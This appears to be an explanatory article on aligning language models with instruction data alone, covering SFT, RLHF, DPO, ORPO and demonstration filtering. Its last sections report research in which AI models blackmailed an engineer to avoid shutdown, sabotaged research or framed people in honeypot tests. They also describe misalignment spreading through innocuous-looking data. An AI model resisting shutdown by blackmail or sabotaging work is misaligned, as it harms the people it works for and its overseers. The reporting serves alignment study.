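# Aligning language models with instruction data alone: preference objectives inside supervised fine-tuning

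## What supervised fine-tuning learns and what preference training adds

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a phase called pre-training. The model learns a great deal from this, but it doesn't learn to answer questions consistently. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pre-trained, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush, then goes on to plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

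Alignment is the further training that turns such a model into one whose answers people want. It usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate demonstrations, each a prompt with one answer. In the second, it trains on preference pairs, each a prompt with two answers and a label marking the better one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite reply with an apology and a new deadline. The preference pair contains that reply and a worse one, "Just say you were busy and didn't have time."

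Lambert describes SFT as the stage where a model learns format and the basis of instruction following, and preference training as largely about style and tastes that are hard to quantify. Current pipelines add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that starts with SFT, continues with six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and ends with preference training.

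A smaller line of research tries to get the effect of preference training from demonstrations alone. This would help teams that have good instructions and answers but no judgements of which answers are better. Whether this can work depends on what a model learns from demonstrations through the SFT loss, and on what information a preference label contains that a demonstration lacks.

### The SFT loss and its optimum

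Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives that answer. SFT minimises the average negative log-probability of the demonstrations in a dataset $D$:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log \pi_\theta(y_j\mid x, y_{<j})\Big].$$

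Now let $p(y\mid x)$ be the distribution of answers from the source of the data, whether that is one expert, a team of contractors or another model. For any prompt, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how varied the source's answers are and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the source's, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Minimising the SFT loss is therefore equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, as Zeng and colleagues show. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, the trained model matches the source's distribution.

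Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the faults in its data as often as they occur there. Suppose 70% of the experts who write the data answer a prompt well and 30% answer it badly. The SFT loss is lowest, at 0.61, for a model that gives the good answer 70% of the time. A model that gave the good answer 99% of the time would be more useful, but its loss would be 1.39. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Direct Preference Optimization*, using the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers.

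SFT minimises the KL divergence with the source distribution $p$ in the first position, so the loss grows without limit when the model gives almost no probability to something the source produces. This pushes the model to spread its probability over everything in the data. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls this mass-covering and concludes that SFT suits close-ended tasks better than open-ended ones. Mass-covering does little harm if every demonstration is good, which is why the data should be chosen carefully.

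Real datasets are finite, and a prompt typically appears in them once, with one answer. Suppose two models each give a short demonstration a probability of 0.2, but one spreads the remaining 0.8 over acceptable paraphrases and the other over rude or false replies. Their SFT losses on this example are equal. The loss does not rank answers that are absent from the data, so which model a team ends up with depends on pre-training, the other demonstrations and how long training runs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) notes that maximum likelihood does not distinguish between making up a fact and picking a different synonym.

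In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small model, on only the preferred replies from HH-RLHF, a public set of dialogues in which people had marked one of two replies as better. The log-probability of the preferred replies rose, but so did that of the rejected replies, which was sometimes higher. They attributed this to the loss having no penalty for rejected replies. Because token probabilities must sum to one, raising the right token does lower the others, but by amounts that depend on how likely they already are, not how bad they are. Good and bad replies to the same prompt also share a topic, a register and much of their wording, so a model that learns to write dialogue gets better at writing both. One small model on one dataset is weak evidence for how large the effect is elsewhere, though the mechanism does not depend on model size.

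### The two-stage pipeline, step by step

The two-stage pipeline is SFT followed by training on preference pairs or on a reward learned from them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, instead uses "two-stage" to mean fitting a reward and then optimising it, without counting SFT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the classic version of the pipeline, OpenAI's InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, collected rankings of model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

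The labels need a model of how people choose. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden quality score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the gap in reward between two answers is 0, the labeller picks each one 50% of the time. The labeller picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons show only the difference in reward between answers to the same prompt, not whether either answer is good.

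A reward model learns from these choices to score new answers. It is usually the SFT model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Developers fit it by maximising the probability of the observed choices, which means minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

The language model then trains to earn a high reward without straying far from where it started:

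$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model (normally the SFT model), and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to it. Staying close matters because the reward model is only reliable on answers like those it was fitted to, and a model that moves too far from the reference can produce nonsense that scores highly. The answers $y$ are sampled from the current model, so the training is on-policy, whereas SFT uses a fixed dataset. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

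Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. They start from a known fact, that the best policy for the objective above has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model and multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. The normaliser $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute. But solving the equation for the reward gives

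$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

and since Bradley–Terry involves only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss in the language model's own probabilities. Its building block is the implicit reward, the scaled log-ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model:

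$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss from above with this quantity in place of a separate reward:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

The implicit reward is positive when training has made an answer more likely than under the reference model, and negative when it has made the answer less likely. Most methods that work from demonstrations alone reuse this reward in some form.

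### One preference pair in numbers

The table shows both losses for the example of the reply to the professor, at the start of training and in three states that the model might reach later. The log-probabilities are invented, and $\beta = 0.1$. The reference model gives the polite reply a log-probability of −42 and the curt one −38. The curt reply is shorter, so it starts out about 55 times as likely.

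| State of the model | Log-prob., polite | Log-prob., curt | Implicit reward, polite | Implicit reward, curt | DPO loss | Gradient weight | SFT loss on polite reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (equal to reference) | −42 | −38 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 42 |
| Polite up, curt down | −38 | −44 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 38 |
| Both down | −45 | −51 | −0.3 | −1.3 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 45 |
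| Both up | −40 | −26 | +0.2 | +1.2 | 1.313 | 0.73 | 40 |

In the second row, the polite reply has gained 4 units of log-probability, so its implicit reward is $0.1\times 4 = 0.4$. The curt reply has lost 6, so its reward is −0.6. The gap is 1.0, which gives $\sigma(1.0) = 0.731$ and a loss of $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. The gradient weight is $\sigma$ applied to the negative of the gap. It scales an update that makes the polite reply more likely and the curt one less likely, and it shrinks as the model learns to rank the polite reply higher.

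The last row exaggerates the pattern that Hong and colleagues observed during SFT. The SFT loss improves from 42 to 40 because it measures only the polite reply. The DPO loss gets much worse because the curt reply gained more log-probability than the polite one, and the gradient weight rises to 0.73 to correct this.

The "both down" row shows a weakness of DPO. The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so it is exactly as low here as in the second row, even though both replies, including the polite one, have become less likely than before training. Zeng and colleagues report an extreme toy case in which a reference model splits its probability equally between two answers and gives a third answer none. After training on one pair that ranks the first answer above the second, a model can minimise the DPO loss while moving nearly all of its probability to the third answer, which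 does not appear in the data. Under the RLHF objective, the optimal model keeps its probability on the first answer. A method that generates its own bad answers and uses the DPO loss has the same weakness, so it needs some way to keep the good answer's probability from falling.

SFT also changes the implicit reward, because every step that makes a demonstration more likely raises its log-ratio against the starting model. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) derive the SFT loss as a special case of learning an implicit reward from demonstrations, with the same relation between policy and reward that DPO uses. On this account, SFT already learns a reward of sorts, but it has no second answer to compare with the demonstration. The derivation depends on measuring the distance between distributions by total variation, so it is one reading of SFT among several.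 The reference model enters the resulting objective only as a constant and drops out of the gradient, so nothing in SFT pulls the model back towards its starting point. Wang, Cheng and colleagues suggest a smaller learning rate to compensate, which in their best case raised the win rate after a later DPO stage from 15.6% to 21.5%.

### What the judgements contribute

Comparisons are often easier to collect than good demonstrations. Liu and colleagues note that properties such as tone or harmlessness are hard to capture in a single correct answer, but a person can readily say which of two answers has more of them. Training on comparisons can also make a model better than the people who wrote its demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and found that people preferred the summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters'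 own 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Some of that advantage came from longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered the feedback-trained models' scores by about five points. Even so, a model trained only to copy the posters' summaries would not be expected to score above 50% against them.

More recently, preference training in the last stage of Chang and colleagues' pipeline raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative-writing prompts. These gains came after seven earlier stages, on tasks where no program can check the answer. Because a model acts as judge in both the training reward and the benchmark, part of the gain may come from preferences that the two judges share.

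It is less obvious why training a reward model first should help. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward model cannot hold more information than the preference pairs it was trained on, and that sampling from the policy adds none. They prove that RLHF and direct maximum likelihood on the same pairs reach the same solution under idealised conditions, chiefly that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions. RLHF still has an advantage in practice, and the explanation they find best supported is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. A simple checker is easier to learn from limited data, and it narrows the search to policies that it scores highly.

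The same argument applies to demonstrations. A method that contrasts demonstrations with the model's own samples, or infers a reward from them, adds no new information about what people prefer. It may make better use of the existing information, for instance if good answers are easy to recognise. Any gain beyond that must come from a judgement that someone made earlier and that reached the model some other way than through the demonstrations.

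### What "instruction data only" allows

On a strict reading, a method that uses only instruction data may draw on the demonstrations, the model in training, answers sampled from that model, and frozen copies of its earlier versions. It may use a sampled answer as a self-generated negative, which means assuming, without comparing the two, that the answer is worse than the demonstration for the same prompt. The strict reading excludes preference pairs, quality scores, reward models, judge models, and any other model that has gone through preference training. A looser reading excludes only preference pairs from the training file.

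The two readings differ over hidden preference labels, which are judgements of quality already built into the data or the set-up. A reader can find most of these labels by asking four questions.

- Who wrote the answers? Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test, and they say plainly that their procedure aligns the model to the preferences of those contractors and of the researchers. Choosing the writers is a judgement about answers, made once and in advance.
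- Who filtered them? Careful people may have picked the examples by hand, as with the small dataset LIMA, or a judge model may have kept the top scorers. The plainest case is a file of "chosen" answers cut out of a preference dataset, like the one in Hong and colleagues' experiment. It looks like a set of demonstrations, yet every row records the outcome of a comparison.
- Which model generated them? *Rufus-Air* used 9.01 million SFT examples from 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human annotation. But many of the answers come from models that had already been through post-training, among them DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.
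- Which model serves as reference? An earlier copy of the model in training brings in nothing new. An already aligned model does, and a method such as PoFT (Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning), which weights demonstrations by how likely aligned models find them, imports those models' preferences through their probabilities.

The question about the generating model probably matters most in practice. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) observes that instruction tuning can stand in for RLHF when a model that has already been through RLHF, such as GPT-4, writes the dataset. The KL result explains why this works. A model that fits GPT-4's answers perfectly reproduces GPT-4's distribution, which already reflects preference training. This is a legitimate approach, and for many teams it is the cheapest way to get a well-behaved model. But a good result from such data is poor evidence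 that preference training is unnecessary, and a team whose own experts wrote its answers cannot assume it will get the same result.

### One stage with preference data

Papers in this area often advertise a single stage, which is a claim about the number of training runs and implies nothing about the labels. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), the method that Hong and colleagues propose, makes a clear example. It trains a pre-trained model directly, with no SFT run beforehand and no reference model, by adding a comparison to the SFT loss:

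$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{OR}}, \qquad L_{\text{OR}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta = \frac{P_\theta}{1-P_\theta}.$$

$P_\theta$ is the average probability per token (a geometric mean), so long answers are not penalized for their length. If the better answer averages 0.6 per token and the worse one 0.5, their odds are 1.5 and 1.0, and the comparison term is $-\log(1.5/2.5) = 0.51$. The SFT term keeps raising the probability of the better answer, which guards against the "both down" outcome in the table above. The formula still requires $y_l$, so the training data must include pairs of answers with the worse one labeled. Hong and colleagues took their pairs from HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback, a public set of answers with quality scores from GPT-4.

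*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) describes a method that puts human judgements into the training text. Each example contains a question, the word "Bad" followed by a poor answer, and the word "Good" followed by an excellent one. The model trains with the ordinary language-modelling loss, applied to the answers but not to the feedback words. Because the two answers often resemble each other, the model could copy the earlier one, so the researchers randomly hide up to 5% of the preceding tokens. In use, the prompt ends with "Good" and the model continues from there. In a test on summaries, hired labellers preferred its output to that of ordinary SFT in 44.0% of comparisons, preferred the SFT output in 28.2%, and judged the rest ties. The loss is the same as in SFT, so the advantage has to come from the data, which were three collections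 of human comparisons, including 19,578 from WebGPT.

SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning) has more stages than ORPO, because it usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT and then runs for several rounds. But the model generates all the negatives itself, so SPIN doesn't need the preference labels that ORPO, as it stands, requires.

A practitioner with demonstrations but no judged answers therefore has four options. The first is to select or write the demonstrations so carefully that a model that copies them faithfully is good enough. The second is to weight them so that some examples or tokens affect training more than others. The third is to contrast them with answers sampled from the model, assuming that the demonstrations are better. The fourth is to infer a reward that would explain the expert's answers and train the model to maximize it.

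## Choosing and writing the demonstrations

SFT trains a model to copy the distribution of its demonstrations, so a team can put its preferences into the data without changing the loss. It can do this by removing bad answers or by writing only good ones.

### How a filter acts like a reward

Suppose a source gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $p(y\mid x)$, and a filter keeps that answer with probability $w(x,y)$. The surviving answers follow the distribution

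$$p_w(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y'\mid x)\,w(x,y')},$$

and SFT on the filtered data trains the model towards $p_w$ instead of $p$. Take again the experts who answer well 70% of the time. A filter that keeps 90% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones turns every 100 answers into 63 good and 3 bad. A model that fits these perfectly gives the good answer 95% of the time.

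The best policy under RLHF has the same form, with $\exp(r/\beta)$ in place of $w$. If the answers come from the reference model and the filter keeps each with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, then SFT on the kept answers has the same optimum as RLHF. In the example, the filter keeps good answers nine times as often as bad ones, which is equivalent to a reward gap of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ when $\beta = 1$.

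A filter can only select from the answers it is given, so filtering the work of mediocre writers yields at most their best work. Rejecting a prompt's only answer also removes the prompt from the training data, and the model then has to work out how to handle it from similar prompts that remain. If every answer to some kind of request is poor, a strict filter removes that kind of request altogether.

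### Building the dataset, step by step

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 demonstrations, using the ordinary SFT loss and no preference training. They aimed for varied prompts and answers in a uniform style. They compared the model with others from April 2023, so the results are out of date, but the paper describes each step in enough detail to follow.

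| Source of the examples | Number | How the researchers chose or wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | Top answer with a score of at least 10, then rules on style |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | The same |
| wikiHow | 200 | Moderated how-to articles, sampled across 19 categories |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | Picked by hand from the most upvoted posts |
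| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | One random example from each of 50 tasks, some edited for style |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | Written by hand in a uniform tone |

The prompts determine which situations the model learns about, so they should be chosen first. Zhou and colleagues sampled fairly evenly across Stack Exchange's communities so that programming wouldn't crowd out topics such as cooking and travel. Prompts should also be clear. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) sorted 1,500 prompts by quality, sampled several answers to each from Llama 3 8B, and scored the answers with a reward model. Both the best and the worst answers scored higher when the prompts were better. When GPT-4o rewrote the weak prompts before DPO training, the model's win rate on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, rose from 39.7% to 47.8%. Filtering the original examples by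 reward instead lowered it to 34.1%. These results are for DPO, but unclear prompts should harm demonstrations too, since even a good writer has to guess what is wanted.

The next step is to write or generate answers to a standard. Zhou and colleagues usually acknowledged the question before answering it, and their early experiments suggested that this consistency improved the model. They also wrote full or partial refusals, with reasons, for 13 harmful requests. A team that generates its answers with a model can put the standard in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, and delete it before training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They then asked a model to rewrite each answer to fit a written standard more closely, which mattered a great deal.

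Filtering demonstrations and fixing their style can be simple, and it keeps the model from learning a forum's habits along with its knowledge. Zhou and colleagues dropped Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or mentioned other answers on the page. They removed links and images but kept code blocks and lists. In the wikiHow articles, they replaced openings such as "This article" with "The following answer".

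Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 epochs (passes through the data), with a learning rate that fell from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ and batches of 32 examples. As training continued, perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose on held-out Stack Exchange answers. This normally means that a model is overfitting, but ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers also rose. They therefore chose a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts. A team that follows the recipe needs someone to inspect the answers and choose a version in the same way.

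### What 1,000 examples achieved

In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of each other model, and said which answer was better or that neither was. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same LLaMa model that the researchers trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples.

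"Equal or better" includes ties, so GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time. DaVinci003 had different pre-training, so the win over it does not show that careful SFT beats RLHF. The comparison with Alpaca is cleaner because both models started from the same pre-trained model, and Alpaca did worse with 52 times as many examples. The researchers separately checked 50 answers and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt and 25 were excellent.

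They tested the reasons for this on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, using 2,000 examples at a time and having ChatGPT grade helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality and style raised the average grade by about 0.5. Training on Stack Exchange also gave significantly better grades than training on wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question, though the researchers concede that the two sites may differ in other ways. Increasing the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold did not improve the grades. This result covers only ChatGPT's grades for general helpfulness, and more data could still improve narrower skills.

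Adding a few examples of a missing kind helped far more. LIMA's training data had no multi-turn conversations, and in ten test conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The 13 refusals in the training data were less effective. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When one user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog and wanted it to look natural, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

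### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and learns from alignment which formats to use when responding to users. If this is right, a small set of demonstrations should be enough, and the model would have little left to learn from preference pairs.

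Experiments on untuned models test the idea more directly. In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared the predictions of pre-trained models with those of their chat versions. For one Llama 2 model, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at more than three-quarters of positions, and many of the differences were in stylistic words, such as greetings, transitions and disclaimers. They then built URIAL, a fixed prompt with general instructions and three sample exchanges, which gets a pre-trained model to answer like an assistant without further training. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews this research and accepts that much of the gap between pre-trained and aligned models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

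Counting the tokens that alignment changes can understate its effect on behaviour. The first few words of an answer may settle whether the model refuses a request, and after them the aligned and unaligned models would continue in much the same way.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tests the claim about capabilities. The researchers trained one copy of a pre-trained model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples for one task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning. The task-specific models did much better on their tasks than the LIMA model. If the LIMA model had lacked only a suitable style, the gap should have been small. The hypothesis is loose enough, though, that a defender could reply that the mathematics examples also brought out a way of working the model had already learned in pre-training.

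In the same experiment, GPT-4o judged the answers to the mathematics problems and preferred the LIMA model's answers more often, although many of them were wrong. The researchers used the same judging instructions as Zhou and colleagues, whose evidence consists mostly of such preferences. A judge can reward an answer's style without checking its substance, so LIMA's win rates support the hypothesis less strongly than they appear to.

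### Choosing a filter

Later research puts more weight on complex examples than LIMA did. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys data selection methods and reports an analysis by a different Liu and colleagues, who compared the quality, complexity and diversity of examples. Complexity, which includes features such as answer length and depth of reasoning, was often the most important for alignment, followed by quality. Diversity mainly prevented overfitting and had diminishing returns. This may not contradict LIMA, which compared varied prompts with an extreme case where every prompt had the same form. Some of the advantage of complex answers may come from their length, since judges often favour longer answers. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the best subset depends on the task and the budget.

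A team selecting demonstrations needs a way to measure the property it wants, and the choice of measure determines whose preferences enter the data. Rules such as LIMA's length limits are the easiest to apply. They reflect the preferences of whoever wrote them and can only check surface features, so a confident but false answer of the right length passes.

A judge model can assess the content of each example. AlpaGasus (2023) asked ChatGPT to score each of Alpaca's 52,000 examples from 0 to 5 and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. DEITA (2023) trained separate scorers for complexity and quality on ChatGPT's ratings. It ranked the examples by the product of the two scores and took them from the top, skipping any too similar to one already chosen. Selecting by these scores passes on ChatGPT's mistakes and, because ChatGPT was trained with RLHF, some of the preferences of OpenAI's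 labellers.

Rejection sampling uses a reward model to choose among several answers to the same prompt. In RAFT (2023), the model in training generates a batch of answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and SFT continues on the best one. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. If $F(y)$ is the share of the model's answers that score below $y$, and ties are negligible, choosing the best of $N$ samples produces the distribution

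$$p_N(y\mid x) = N\,F(y)^{N-1}\,p(y\mid x).$$

With four samples, an answer of median quality becomes half as likely, because $4 \times 0.5^3 = 0.5$. An answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and one at the 25th percentile only 0.06 times as likely. Raising $N$ selects more strongly for answers with high scores, including those the reward model scores highly by mistake.

RRHF (2023) also scores several answers to each prompt with a reward model but does not discard the worse ones. Its loss has an SFT term for the best answer and a penalty whenever a lower-scoring answer has a higher average log-probability per token than a higher-scoring one. RRHF therefore trains on a ranking, which contains the same information as a set of preference pairs.

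| Method of selection | Where the judgement comes from | Does it count as "instruction data only"? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on length and format | Whoever wrote the rules | Yes |
| Votes on a website | The website's users | Only on the looser reading |
| Scores from a judge model (AlpaGasus, DEITA) | The judge, and the people whose preferences trained it | Only on the looser reading |
| Best of several samples (RAFT) | The preference data behind the reward model | Only on the looser reading |
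| Ranking several samples (RRHF) | The preference data behind the reward model | No, because the training data include the ranking |

By this standard, LIMA does not strictly rely on instruction data alone, since users' votes helped to select 550 of its 1,000 examples. This matters little to a team that wants a good model and has a suitable judge, but it matters more when the team's standards differ from the judge's, for instance in law or medicine, because the filter will remove answers that the team's own experts would have kept. Giving doubtful examples less weight, instead of discarding them, would let the model still learn something from them.

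### When removing examples does not remove the behaviour

Filters are often meant to stop a model from learning an unwanted behaviour, and recent experiments suggest that this is much harder than raising average quality. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours that appeared after SFT in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, including bold formatting, a liberal lean, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They used a judge model, a classifier on the model's internal activations and other methods to score about 25,000 training examples for how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour. Then they removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained.

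For most behaviours, filtering did no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say it any less. Deleting every bold marker from the data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text either. The exception was refusal, which filtering did reduce.

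The scoring methods were not at fault, since filtering worked when the misaligned behaviour came from an identifiable part of the data. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. When the judge model chose which half of the data to delete, it removed 97% of the financial examples, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to zero.

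Rosser and Lee's best guess about the other behaviours is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Before SFT, OLMo 3 had already been trained on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning, which may have given it an assistant persona with many linked habits. Almost any SFT data would then bring out all of them. As evidence, they found that training on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviours, though some more weakly, but did not increase refusal. A team that wants its model to refuse certain requests should therefore include demonstrations of refusal. Rosser and Lee trained small add-on weights on about 1% of the full dataset, so the result may differ for full training runs.

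The choice of model that writes the answers can matter more than the choice of prompts. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied odd traits that Gemini models showed after SFT. They traced two of these, confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in one contrived test, largely to the teacher, the model that had generated the SFT answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the trait, while dropping the prompts did not.

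Subliminal learning, which Anthropic describes in joint research with other groups, is an extreme version of this effect. A teacher model that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. Misalignment can spread the same way, through data that look harmless. The effect appears only when teacher and student share a base model. Filtering the text for bad content could not catch it, so a team that uses a model from the same family to write its answers should test that model's behaviour first.

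Demonstrations can pass on good traits just as well. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pre-training and SFT. Both versions scored very similarly on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, alignment dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. For these models, training after SFT seems to have added little to safety. The researchers caution against extending this to other model families. The result also doesn't show that a team could skip preference training, since the SFT answers may come from models that have had it.

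### Teaching values by demonstration

Kutasov and colleagues tested how much demonstrations can change a model's behaviour in ethical dilemmas. Earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team measured such misbehaviour with three honeypots, which are tests that give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The unethical options were blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. In most of the experiments, the team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

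The first training set was about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, which a judge model had filtered so that the assistant never took the unethical option. Training on these only reduced misbehaviour to 15%. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF did even worse, which the researchers attribute to that model being poor at recognising good behaviour in such scenarios.

The team then generated new answers to the same kind of scenario, with added system prompt instructions such as being transparent and leaving final decisions to people. The assistant in these transcripts acted as before but explained its ethical reasons more often. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

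| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, filtered for good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that give ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, scaled up | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
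| The same advice without the final rewrite | about the same | 19% |

In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant, which has no tools, only gives advice. These conversations look much less like the honeypots, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the honeypots. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies mostly improved the honeypot scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model trained partly on such data, almost never blackmailed but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training.

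Most of the advice dataset's effect came from having Claude revise the answers. After a model drafted an answer, Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, and revised the answer to fit it better. Without this revision, misbehaviour was 19%. Skipping the earlier rewrite of the prompts made little difference, with misbehaviour at 2%.

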